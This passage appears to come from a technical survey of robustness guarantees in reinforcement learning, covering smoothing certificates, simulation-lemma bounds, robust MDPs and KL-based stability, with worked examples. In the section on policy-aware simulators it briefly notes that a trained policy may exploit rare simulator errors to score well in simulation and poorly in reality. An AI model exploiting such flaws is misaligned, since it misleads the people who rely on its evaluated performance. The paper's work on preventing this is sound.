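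Mu and colleagues use total variation for budgets that limit the sum of absolute changes rather than their Euclidean length. That sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so the formula for policy smoothing also applies to these budgets and gives the better figure of 0.78. For Euclidean budgets, they use a different distance that fits Gaussian noise more closely.

On Cartpole and Freeway, they report higher certificates than policy smoothing for larger budgets, most clearly on Freeway, but the advantage shrinks as the noise grows. The gain from any such method is limited. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as a noisy reading rises, a single error lowers the probability of passing each threshold by the full amount in Kumar and colleagues' formula. Knowing the exact distribution of returns without errors is therefore not enough, alone, to certify a higher average. Any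 valid improvement must come from finer thresholds or from losing less to sampling error.

### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters, and in September 2026 this line of work reached objectives that penalise them. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify the exponential utility of the return $G$:

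$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr],\qquad \beta<0.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $U_\beta$ approaches the average return. More negative values of $\beta$ give more weight to bad outcomes. A policy that always earns 5 has a utility of 5. A policy that earns 10 or 1 with equal probability has a higher average, 5.5, but with $\beta=-0.6$ its utility is about 2.1.

Their method extends that of Mu and colleagues, and both papers place the whole error at the first step in their calculations. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that an early error affects everything after it. That reason isn't enough on its own, because a late error at a critical moment could do more harm. The proof for policy smoothing completes the justification by showing that the limit on how much the probability of any event can change is the same for errors spread over an episode as for one error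 at the start.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of risk aversion on three tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, Cartpole, and deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. The noise had standard deviations of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. Risk-averse training generally led to higher certificates than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average return. More risk aversion helped only up to a point. In the landing task, certificates for the average return improved as $\beta$ in training went from $-0.3$ to $-0.7$ and fell at $-0.8$.

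They explain the pattern using the machine example. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so a misread gauge is less likely to change the decision. If the policy becomes too cautious, the cost of frequent early repairs lowers the certificate again. The claim about misread gauges is not quite convincing, since a gauge can be misread near a low repair threshold as easily as near a high one. A likelier benefit is that the machine still has some life left when an error delays the repair.

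The gains at large budgets are also weak evidence that risk-averse training makes a policy's actions respond less to errors. In the landing task the budgets ran up to 1, which is 20 standard deviations of the noise. Even at a budget of 0.2, the smoothing formula gives a certificate of only 0.003 for a success rate of 0.9. Certificates in this range depend almost entirely on a policy's lowest returns, which risk-averse training improves anyway. Li and colleagues report no returns under attack, so their results don't show how close any of the certificates are to the true worst case.

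Still, an engineer can reasonably tune risk aversion in training to get a better certificate. But picking the highest of several certificates favours estimates that are high by chance, so the engineer should recompute the chosen one on new episodes.

### Are the budgets too small to matter?

For images, these budgets largely describe changes that hardly ever occur, which is a common objection to them. The Pong policies receive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a single frame by 0.01 everywhere is an error of length $0.01\times84=0.84$. With noise of 0.1, that is more than eight standard deviations, and the certificate is too weak to be useful. A budget of 0.05, spread evenly over one frame, allows each pixel to change by only 0.0006. New lighting or a turned camera far exceeds this budget, and robustness to small attacks often does not carry over to such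 natural changes.

A certificate covers every change inside the budget, whether an attacker, a rounding error or a loose cable caused it, so the analyst needn't guess which pattern of errors would be worst. This can be very useful when observations have few components. Suppose one of Cartpole's four readings is wrong by a constant 0.01 for all 200 steps. The total length of the error is $0.01\times\sqrt{200}\approx0.14$. With noise of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.95, the certified rate is about 0.83. The same figure holds if the reading drifts, flickers or fails at the worst moment, as long as the total length is no greater.

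So the objection applies to particular budgets more than to certificates in general. An analyst can test the objection by converting known faults, such as the tolerance on a sensor's data sheet, into lengths and comparing them with the certified budget. If the faults exceed the budget, perturbation tests of those specific faults are more informative. Even a large certified budget covers only errors in observation, not changes in the dynamics.

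As with rewording tests, a policy can do well by ignoring its observations. In a deterministic video game it could even win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, so Kumar and colleagues used versions of the games that sometimes repeat the player's last action at random.

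## Bounding the effect of altered environment dynamics

Certificates for altered observations apply only if the environment's dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics change, the same action in the same state can lead to a different next state, and every later step starts from there. A small change in each transition can therefore have a large effect over a long episode.

### How small errors compound

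*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a two-state example that we can picture as a machine. The machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 after it breaks. It never breaks in the old context, but in the new one it breaks with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays broken.

When transitions are compared one at a time, 99 out of 100 are unchanged. But the probability that the machine still works after 100 steps is only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. Without discounting, the average return falls by 4% over 10 steps, from 10 to 9.56, and by 37% over 100 steps, from 100 to 63.4.

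In short episodes the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because a longer episode has more chances of a breakdown and each breakdown adds more to the loss. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers run learned simulators for fewer than 10 steps at a time.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, limits this effect for any fixed policy. Let $P_s$ be the distribution of the next state when the policy acts in state $s$ in the old context, and $Q_s$ the same in the new context. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ limits the L1 distance between them, which is twice the total variation:

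$$\sum_{s'}|P_s(s')-Q_s(s')|\le\epsilon_T\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and differ between the contexts by at most $\epsilon_R$. The *value* of a state, $V_P(s)$ or $V_Q(s)$, is the expected discounted return from that state onwards, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The lemma states that

$$|V_P(s)-V_Q(s)|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

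The usual proof is recursive. A state's value is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. If the rewards are unchanged, subtracting this equation for one context from the same equation for the other gives

$$V_P(s)-V_Q(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl(P_s(s')-Q_s(s')\bigr)V_P(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}Q_s(s')\bigl(V_P(s')-V_Q(s')\bigr).$$

1. The first sum compares two averages of the same values. The distributions differ by at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of their probability, and moving probability from one state to another changes its value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first term is therefore at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$.
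2. The second term is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap in value at any state.
3. Together these give $\Delta\le\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma\Delta$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

The machine shows where this argument is wasteful. With $\gamma=0.99$, a working machine is worth 100 in the old context and a broken one is worth 0 in both. The first term is $0.99\times0.01\times100=0.99$. The true gap for a working machine satisfies

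$$\Delta=0.99+0.99\,(0.99\,\Delta+0.01\times0),$$

because the two contexts agree about the broken machine. The solution is about 49.75. Step 2 treats the broken machine as if it also had the largest gap, which gives $\Delta=0.99+0.99\,\Delta$ and a solution of 99.

### The exact bound

Lobel and Parr removed this waste by calculating how much probability the two contexts still share after each step.

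1. The *overlap* of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half their L1 distance. A working machine's next state has an overlap of 0.99 between the two contexts.
2. Both contexts start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first.
3. Wherever the shared probability lies, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it is still shared after the next step. After $t$ steps, the overlap is therefore at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$.
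4. At worst, the probability that is no longer shared earns a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, while the shared part earns rewards that differ by $\epsilon_R$. The average rewards after $t$ steps then differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$.
5. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

$$|V_P(s)-V_Q(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

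*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds up the errors, which bounds the total variation after $H$ steps by the smaller of 1 and $H$ times the error per step. For an error of 0.01 per step, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and provides no information, while the overlap argument still bounds the total variation by 0.63.

The new bound rises less steeply as $\epsilon_T$ grows. At $\epsilon_T=\epsilon_R=0$, its slopes in $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_R$ are $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. These are the coefficients in the old lemma, so the old lemma is the linear approximation to the new bound for small errors. The table compares the two bounds for $\gamma=0.99$ and unchanged rewards, where no return can exceed 100.

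| L1 error $\epsilon_T$ | Old bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The machine's 1% risk of breaking corresponds to an error of 0.02 and lowers its return by exactly 49.75. At an error of 0.1, the old bound of 495 is uninformative, because returns lie between 0 and 100. The exact bound still guarantees that a policy with a return of 100 keeps a return of at least about 17. No smaller bound that uses only $\gamma$, $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_R$ can be valid, because for any values of them, a machine of this kind reaches the exact bound.

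With unchanged rewards, the bound as a share of the maximum return is

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta},\qquad \delta=\epsilon_T/2.$$

To guarantee a loss of at most 10%, $\delta$ must be no more than about 0.0011, or one transition in 900. This is demanding because, even for a state with just two equally likely successors, estimating their probabilities with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 observations of that state alone.

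The lemma also applies to training. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the old context falls short of the best policy for the new one by at most twice the bound. This limit is 18 points for an error of 0.002 and 99.5 points for an error of 0.02, which is almost no guarantee.

### Visits and differences in value

The exact bound is still a worst case over all environments and policies. It uses the largest transition error anywhere, even in states the policy never reaches, and assumes that the error moves the system from the best possible state to the worst.

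Suppose a mechanic repairs the broken machine with probability 0.5 at each step, in both contexts. The transition error is still 0.02, so the bound is still 49.75. But in the old context a broken machine is now worth 98.02, almost as much as a working one, so the 1% risk of breaking lowers the return only from 100 to 98.08.

An exact formula explains the difference. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) states it for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. With unchanged rewards and a starting state $s_0$, it becomes

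$$V_Q(s_0)-V_P(s_0)=\gamma\sum_s d_Q(s)\sum_{s'}\bigl(Q_s(s')-P_s(s')\bigr)V_P(s').$$

Here $d_Q(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in the new context, with later visits discounted. The loss depends on how often the policy visits the states with altered transitions and on how much the possible next states differ in value. The next table applies the formula to three versions of the machine, each with a 1% risk of breaking.

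| Version | Discounted visits to the state with the risk | Value lost in a breakdown | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 |
| Repairs with probability 0.5 | 98.08 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| No repairs, risk only at the first step | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

An analyst who can simulate only the old context can't evaluate this formula, because it depends on how often the policy visits each state in the new context. Swapping the two contexts lets the simulator supply the visit frequencies, but the formula then needs values from the new context. The formula still shows that the simulator's accuracy matters most in states that the policy visits often and where a different next state would greatly reduce the expected return.

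*Memphis* (2026) uses a similar bound for a simulated task that tests language-model agents. It divides the error at each step into departures from the facts given to the simulator, errors in estimated quantities such as a shop's stock, and errors in situations that nobody observed, where the simulator draws facts from assumed ranges. *Memphis* does not estimate the size of these errors, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee. It also warns that an agent from another model family may rely more on the assumed facts, so a simulator that is adequate for one agent may be inadequate for another.

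Another version of the lemma replaces the largest error with an average over the data used to build the simulator. Luo and colleagues describe one that uses the average KL divergence and adds a second term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. Averaging makes the error easier to measure, but the bound is very loose for long horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$, an average divergence of 0.00005 already gives a bound of 99 out of a possible 100, even for the policy that collected the data.

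Choosing between policies can require less accuracy than predicting their returns. If a simulator overestimates the returns of two policies by 20 points each, it still ranks them correctly. According to *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, the error in the estimated difference between two policies' returns is the difference between the errors in the two estimates. These errors may not match, especially when the policies visit different states. If the analyst knows only that each estimate is within $\tau$ of the true return, selecting the highest estimate is guaranteed to identify the best policy only when its true return exceeds every other policy's by more than $2\tau$.

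### Simulators trained for the policies they must evaluate

Developers usually train a simulator to predict the next state accurately on average. A policy trained in that simulator may then find a rare error and exploit it, with an excellent return in simulation and a poor one in reality. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a different objective. If $Q$ is the real environment, $P$ the simulator and $J$ the average return, they look for the simulator that solves

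$$\min_P\max_\pi|J(\pi,Q)-J(\pi,P)|.$$

This simulator minimizes the worst-case evaluation error across policies. It can leave out details that don't affect any policy's return, such as static on a background television, and use its limited capacity for those that do.

Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues use prediction errors to guide the search. A separate critic network estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and simulated next states. A data-collecting policy receives this distance as its reward, which leads it to states where the simulator is wrong. The simulator then trains on the data collected there, and the cycle repeats.

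Dann and colleagues prove that the simulator's estimate of any policy's return is wrong by at most $\gamma L$ times the largest discounted sum of prediction errors that any policy can accumulate, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the values in the simulator. The theorem gives only an upper bound, although they call it a duality. The policy that accumulates the most prediction error need not be the one whose return is estimated worst, because some errors cancel and others barely affect the value.

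A related guarantee multiplies the average error over the training data by $\gamma L\kappa$. The *coverage constant* $\kappa$ is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of a policy's discounted visits to the pair divided by the pair's share of the data. Since the visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, $\kappa$ is at least 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. If a policy visits a pair that is absent from the data, $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

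Dann and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as those where a robot touches the ground. In these regions, a standard simulator's prediction errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. On a pendulum task, the new method had a lower error than the standard simulator in sensitive regions (0.081 versus 0.178) but a higher average error (0.076 versus 0.055). The standard simulator trained only on the initial data, while the new method could also collect data from the difficult regions, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

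A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the target environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return in the target environment on all four tasks, while those trained with the standard method failed on three. This is a fairer comparison, but the methods differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the simulator, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. The target environments were also simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a physical robot.

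### Robust Markov decision processes

An analyst with a full model of the old context can compute a worst case for a given policy. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces its transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ of possible ones, such as all those within a given radius of an estimate. Researchers often describe the search for the worst case as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the transitions after the policy is fixed.

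Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the theory. For a fixed policy, the worst-case values satisfy

$$V(s)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal U}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}Q(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

This is the *worst-case Bellman equation*. To solve it, the analyst starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 690 rounds are enough to reduce it a thousandfold.

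The minimum is easy to find if the set limits the total variation for each state and action. Suppose the reward does not depend on the next state, and three possible next states have values of 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, the worst case shifts 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, and the average value falls from 8.2 to 7.2.

For the machine with repairs, a radius of 0.01 allows a working machine to break with probability 0.01 and the chance of repair to fall from 0.5 to 0.49. Solving the equation gives a worst-case return of 98.04. For the same size of change, the exact form of the simulation lemma guarantees a return of only 50.25, because it does not use the fact that breakdowns are brief.

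### Why separate choices make the result pessimistic

The equation gives the exact worst case only if the transitions in each state can vary independently of those in other states. This assumption is called *rectangularity*, because the set of allowed combinations is a product, like the points in a rectangle. Many researchers use a stronger version, in which the transitions can vary independently for each state and action. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this version as a special case of the per-state one.

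Grand-Clément presents a proof that, without rectangularity, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below some number can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

But real causes often affect many states at once. Suppose a drone flies to a site and back in a constant wind. A tailwind on the way out is a headwind on the way back, so the drone arrives on time with probability $0.5+w$ on the first leg and $0.5-w$ on the second, where $w$ lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. The expected number of on-time arrivals is always 1. If we take the worst case for each leg separately, the drone faces a headwind both times and the expected number falls to 0.6, which no constant wind could produce.

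Choosing the worst-case transition probabilities separately for each action can make the result even more pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first of two actions leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is either 0 or 1. Otherwise, they lead to a bad state. A policy that picks each action half the time reaches the good state half the time, whichever value $p$ has. If the worst $p$ were chosen separately for each action (0 for the first and 1 for the second), both actions would always lead to the bad state.

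The same example shows that a policy can benefit from memory. The system returns to its starting state every second step, so a policy that remembers the first result can choose the right action from then on. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state, its worst-case return is 49.3, compared with 24.9 for choosing at random every time. The worst-case equation above applies only to policies that depend on just the current state. If a policy has memory and the environment has only a few unknown constants, testing the policy at many values of those constants is likely to be more informative, although it gives no guarantee for the values in between.

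A set based on total variation is also pessimistic because it allows transitions to any state in the model, even one that the system could not physically reach in a single step. The analyst can exclude impossible next states from the set, or use Wasserstein distance so that moving probability to more distant states uses up more of the radius.

A pessimistic certificate is still valid, because separate choices only add contexts to the set. If the drone's operator needs an average of 0.5 punctual legs, the result of 0.6 is sufficient. If the operator needs 0.8, the analyst should check whether the worst case is physically possible before rejecting the policy. The certificate assumes that the set contains the real dynamics, which depends on the radius chosen and on whether unrecorded causes have biased the estimate at the set's centre.

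### The cost of robustness in data

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether training a policy for its worst case needs more data than ordinary training depends on how the uncertainty set measures distance. The paper studies environments with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where nature chooses the dynamics separately for each state and action. The table shows how many samples from the old context a learner needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, to come within $\tau$ of the best possible return in ordinary training or the best worst-case return in robust training.

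| Objective | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary return | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\tau^2}$ |
| Worst case, total variation, radius $\rho$ above $1-\gamma$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\rho\,\tau^2}$ |
| Worst case, chi-squared divergence, radius about 1 | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\tau^2}$ |

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a total-variation radius of 0.1, robust training needs about a tenth as many samples as ordinary training. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of worst-case values. The worst-case dynamics can send the system to the worst state with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, so a good starting state helps for only about ten steps. The worst-case values of any two states therefore differ by at most 10.1, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100.

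Chi-squared divergence is the sum of $(Q(x)-P(x))^2/P(x)$ over all outcomes $x$. With a radius of 1, robust training needs about 100 times as many samples as ordinary training, probably because this measure allows rare outcomes to become much more common. An outcome with a probability of 0.0001 can rise to about 0.01, so a learner that misses it in the data may badly misjudge the worst case.

The saving under total variation comes partly from measuring accuracy as an absolute error rather than as a share of the range. An error of 1 point is 1% of a range of 100 but 10% of a range of 10. If the robust learner must also come within 1% of its range, $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the formula gives ten times as many samples as ordinary training. The results also assume that the learner can request a sample from any state and action, which is usually possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

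## Measuring how much the mix of cases can change before the policy fails

The worst-case Bellman equation requires a model of every transition. Often the analyst has only a list of episodes with their total costs, from a simulator or from earlier use of the policy, but this is enough to study a change in the mix of cases. If episodes with heavy traffic become twice as common, the new average cost is a weighted average of the recorded costs that gives those episodes more weight. As with the reweighted Sobol indices, the analyst needs no further runs, provided that the distribution of costs within each kind of episode stays the same.

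This example uses two invented policies. Policy A costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its mean cost is 1. Policy B costs 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its mean cost is 1.2. The operator wants the mean cost to stay below 2.

### The worst reweighting within a KL radius

Let $p_i$ be the original weight of episode $i$ (usually $1/n$ for each of $n$ episodes) and $C_i$ its cost. The analyst looks for the new weights $q_i$ that solve

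$$\max_q \sum_i q_i C_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

A little more weight on episode $i$ raises the mean cost at the rate $C_i$ and the KL divergence at the rate $\ln(q_i/p_i)+1$. In the worst case, there is a rate $\alpha$ at which extra cost trades against extra divergence, and $C_i-\alpha\ln(q_i/p_i)$ has the same value for every episode. Otherwise, moving weight between episodes could raise the mean further within the same radius. Solving for $q_i$, with $\lambda=1/\alpha$, gives

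$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\lambda C_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\lambda C_j}}.$$

These weights are an *exponential tilt* of the old ones. Each extra unit of cost multiplies an episode's weight by $e^\lambda$, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. The analyst raises $\lambda$ from zero until the divergence reaches $\rho$. For policy A, $\lambda=0.081$ multiplies the weight of the costly outcome by 2.25 relative to the free one. The probability of the costly outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the mean cost rises to 2, and the divergence is about 0.044.

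### A rule for small radii

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives a simple approximation. Let $m$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the cost under the old weights. For small $\lambda$, the tilt raises the mean by about $\lambda\sigma^2$ and has a divergence of about $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Setting the divergence equal to $\rho$ gives $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}/\sigma$, so

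$$\text{worst-case mean cost}\approx m+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

The next term in the approximation is $\kappa_3\rho/(3\sigma^2)$, where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is positive when a policy has occasional very high costs. Policy A has a standard deviation of 3, so the rule gives a worst-case mean of 1.42 at a radius of 0.01. Adding the next term raises this to 1.45, which matches the exact answer. Policy B has a standard deviation of 0.98 and a worst-case mean of 1.34 at the same radius. A has a lower mean cost than B in the old context, but its worst-case mean is higher than B's at any radius above about 0.004.

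The worst-case mean rises with the square root of the radius, so even a small radius matters. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 raises the worst-case mean as much as increasing it from 0.01 to 0.04.

Lam also covers episodes of many independent draws from one distribution, such as service times, when the same change affects every draw. Suppose an episode has 100 service times, each with a standard deviation of one minute. A radius of 0.001 for the distribution of a single service time raises the worst-case total by about $100\sqrt{0.002}\approx4.5$ minutes. Reweighting whole episodes gives the same figure at a radius of 0.1, because the divergences of independent draws add. The analyst therefore has to say whether a radius applies to one draw or to a whole episode. In a queue, where one delay causes others, reweighting whole episodes can give a more pessimistic result, because it also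 allows long service times to occur together.

### Other distances measure other kinds of spread

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define *worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which the worst-case mean rises as the radius grows from zero. They show that it measures the spread of the costs, and that the kind of spread depends on which distance is used.

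| Distance with radius $\rho$ | Approximate rise in the worst-case mean |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | $\rho$ enters through its root: $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation |
| Total variation | $\rho$ times the gap between the highest and lowest cost |
| Wasserstein | $\rho$ times the steepest rise in cost per unit of distance between cases |

(Gotoh and colleagues use the L1 distance, so their formula has half the gap.)

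The total-variation figure depends on the highest-cost outcome, however rare it is. Suppose one policy has a cost of 4 in half of its episodes and another has a cost of 10 in one episode out of a hundred, and both have a cost of 0 otherwise. For small radii, the first is more sensitive under KL divergence because its costs have the larger standard deviation (2, against about 1). The second is more sensitive under total variation because the gap between its highest and lowest costs is larger (10, against 4).

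Calculating the Wasserstein figure requires knowing how the cost depends on the case, not just a list of costs. If a job's cost rises by at most 3 for each extra minute of work, a shift of 0.1 minutes in Wasserstein distance raises the mean cost by at most 0.3. In an inventory problem that Gotoh and colleagues analyse, this measure cannot distinguish between order quantities that lie between the lowest and highest recorded demand, because the steepest slope of cost against demand is the same for all of them. They also warn that choosing a decision to reduce one of these sensitivities can increase another.

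### Stability as the distance to failure

An analyst can also fix the tolerable cost and ask how large a shift would exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the *stability* of a policy at a threshold $y$ as

$$I_y=\min_Q\bigl\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ge y\bigr\}.$$

This looks like a search over all possible distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number:

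$$I_y=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\bigl\{\lambda y-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda C}]\bigr\}.$$

To see why, let $P_\lambda$ be the exponential tilt of $P$. For any distribution $Q$ with a finite divergence from $P$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda C}].$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and the mean cost under $Q$ is at least $y$, so every value of $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the size of the shift. The bound is exact when $Q$ is itself a tilt with mean cost $y$.

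The computation has three steps:

1. Choose a trial value of $\lambda$ and compute the tilted weights.
2. Compute the mean cost under those weights. If it is below $y$, raise $\lambda$, and if it is above $y$, lower it. Repeat until the two match.
3. Put the final $\lambda$ into the formula for $I_y$.

For policy A and a threshold of 2, the search ends at $\lambda=0.081$, and the stability is $0.162-\ln(0.9+0.1\times2.25)\approx0.044$. Policy B reaches a mean cost of 2 only if every episode costs 2. The probability of that outcome must therefore rise from 0.6 to 1, which gives a stability of $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$. This is a limiting case because the threshold equals the highest possible cost, so the formula approaches 0.51 as $\lambda$ grows but has no peak at any finite $\lambda$. Policy A has the lower mean cost, but a much smaller change in the mix of cases can raise it to the threshold.

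The ranking depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Stability of A | Stability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.51 |

At a threshold of 1.25, B is the more fragile policy because its mean is already 1.2. An analyst should therefore plot stability over a range of thresholds unless the operator has a firm limit.

A cost threshold is usually easier to choose than a radius. An operator may know from a contract or a budget that a mean cost of 2 is unacceptable, but few people can tell whether a KL divergence of 0.05 is large. Namkoong and colleagues give this as the main reason for their definition. With a common threshold, the analyst can compare policies without choosing a radius. But to decide whether a stability of 0.044 is enough, the analyst still needs evidence of how large real shifts are.

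Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the s-value as $e^{-I}$, where $I$ is the smallest KL divergence that changes the sign of a statistical estimate. We can apply this to the cost minus the threshold, which changes sign when the policy fails. Values near 1 then mean that a tiny shift is enough to make the policy fail. Policy A has an s-value of 0.96 and policy B has one of 0.6. From experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but they add that the limit should depend on the shifts one expects.

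### An outcome that nobody recorded

Suppose the new context adds a 1% chance of a cost of 200, which neither policy had incurred before. If the other outcomes keep their proportions, A's mean cost rises to 2.99 and B's to 3.19. Both policies fail, although only 1% of the probability has moved.

The new cost is outside the support of the old distribution, so the KL divergence of this change is infinite. The stabilities of 0.044 and 0.51 are correct for every reweighting of the old outcomes, but neither covers this change, so B's higher stability is not evidence that B is safer against it.

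Namkoong and colleagues consider the restriction minor in practice, because a model of the costs can often have a long, continuous range. That is reasonable if the simulator generates extreme costs with realistic probabilities. But the restriction still matters to an analyst who has only a list of episodes, because no reweighting can raise the mean cost above the highest cost on the list.

### Three scheduling policies in a simulated queue

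Namkoong and colleagues tested stability on a server that handles three types of job over 100 units of time. A job that spends time $x$ in the system costs $x^2$, $3x^2$ or $6x^2$, depending on its type. They compared three policies:

- First-in-first-out serves jobs in order of arrival.
- The generalised c-mu rule (Gc-mu) looks at the oldest job of each type and multiplies the rate at which its cost is rising by the service rate for that type. It serves the type with the highest product. If all types have the same service rate, a job of the most expensive type that has waited 2 units comes before one of the cheapest type that has waited 10, because $2\times6\times2=24$ exceeds $2\times1\times10=20$.
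- DQN is the algorithm from the gridworld experiments, here trained on constant arrival and service rates.

They ran 100,000 episodes under the training conditions and set the threshold at about 3,721, roughly twice DQN's average cost.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gc-mu | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| DQN | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First-in-first-out | 2,337 | 0.108 |

DQN had the lowest average cost, but Gc-mu was slightly more stable, and its lead grew at higher thresholds. To check whether this predicted performance under actual changes, Namkoong and colleagues simulated five shifts:

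1. Arrival rates rise steadily.
2. Arrival rates jump suddenly.
3. Service rates fall steadily.
4. Arrival rates rise while service rates fall.
5. Arrival rates go up and down in a regular cycle.

The Gc-mu rule kept using the old service rates even when they were wrong, yet Namkoong and colleagues report that it was much more robust than DQN. This supports the ranking, but a gap of 0.011 is narrow, and they note that deep reinforcement learning can be sensitive even to the random seed. Another training run could plausibly have reversed the order at this threshold.

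The stabilities are also hard to use as guarantees. A shift smaller than the stability cannot push the mean cost past the threshold, but a larger one may also be harmless. Suppose jobs arrive independently at a constant rate, with 100 expected per episode. A 10% increase in this rate has a KL divergence of about 0.48 for the whole episode, twice Gc-mu's stability. The guarantee therefore does not cover this increase, which may be far too small to double the cost.

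### Why high thresholds need so much data

The estimate of stability depends on the average of $e^{\lambda C}$, and a high threshold requires a large $\lambda$. A few very costly episodes then dominate the average, and the recorded data may contain none of them.

Suppose policy B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of costing 200. Its true stability at a threshold of 2 is about 0.011, because a small increase in the probability of this outcome is enough to make the policy fail. But 1,000 recorded episodes have about a 90% chance of not including the outcome, and the estimate will then be close to 0.51. If policy A has the same rare outcome, its true stability is about 0.013, so A becomes the more stable of the two instead of B.

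If costs are exponentially distributed with mean $m$, the best tilt is $\lambda=1/m-1/y$. The average of $e^{\lambda C}$ then has finite variance only if $2\lambda<1/m$, that is, if the threshold $y$ is less than $2m$. In that case, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. For thresholds above $2m$, the error shrinks roughly like $n^{-m/y}$, so at $y=5m$ halving it takes about 32 times as many episodes.

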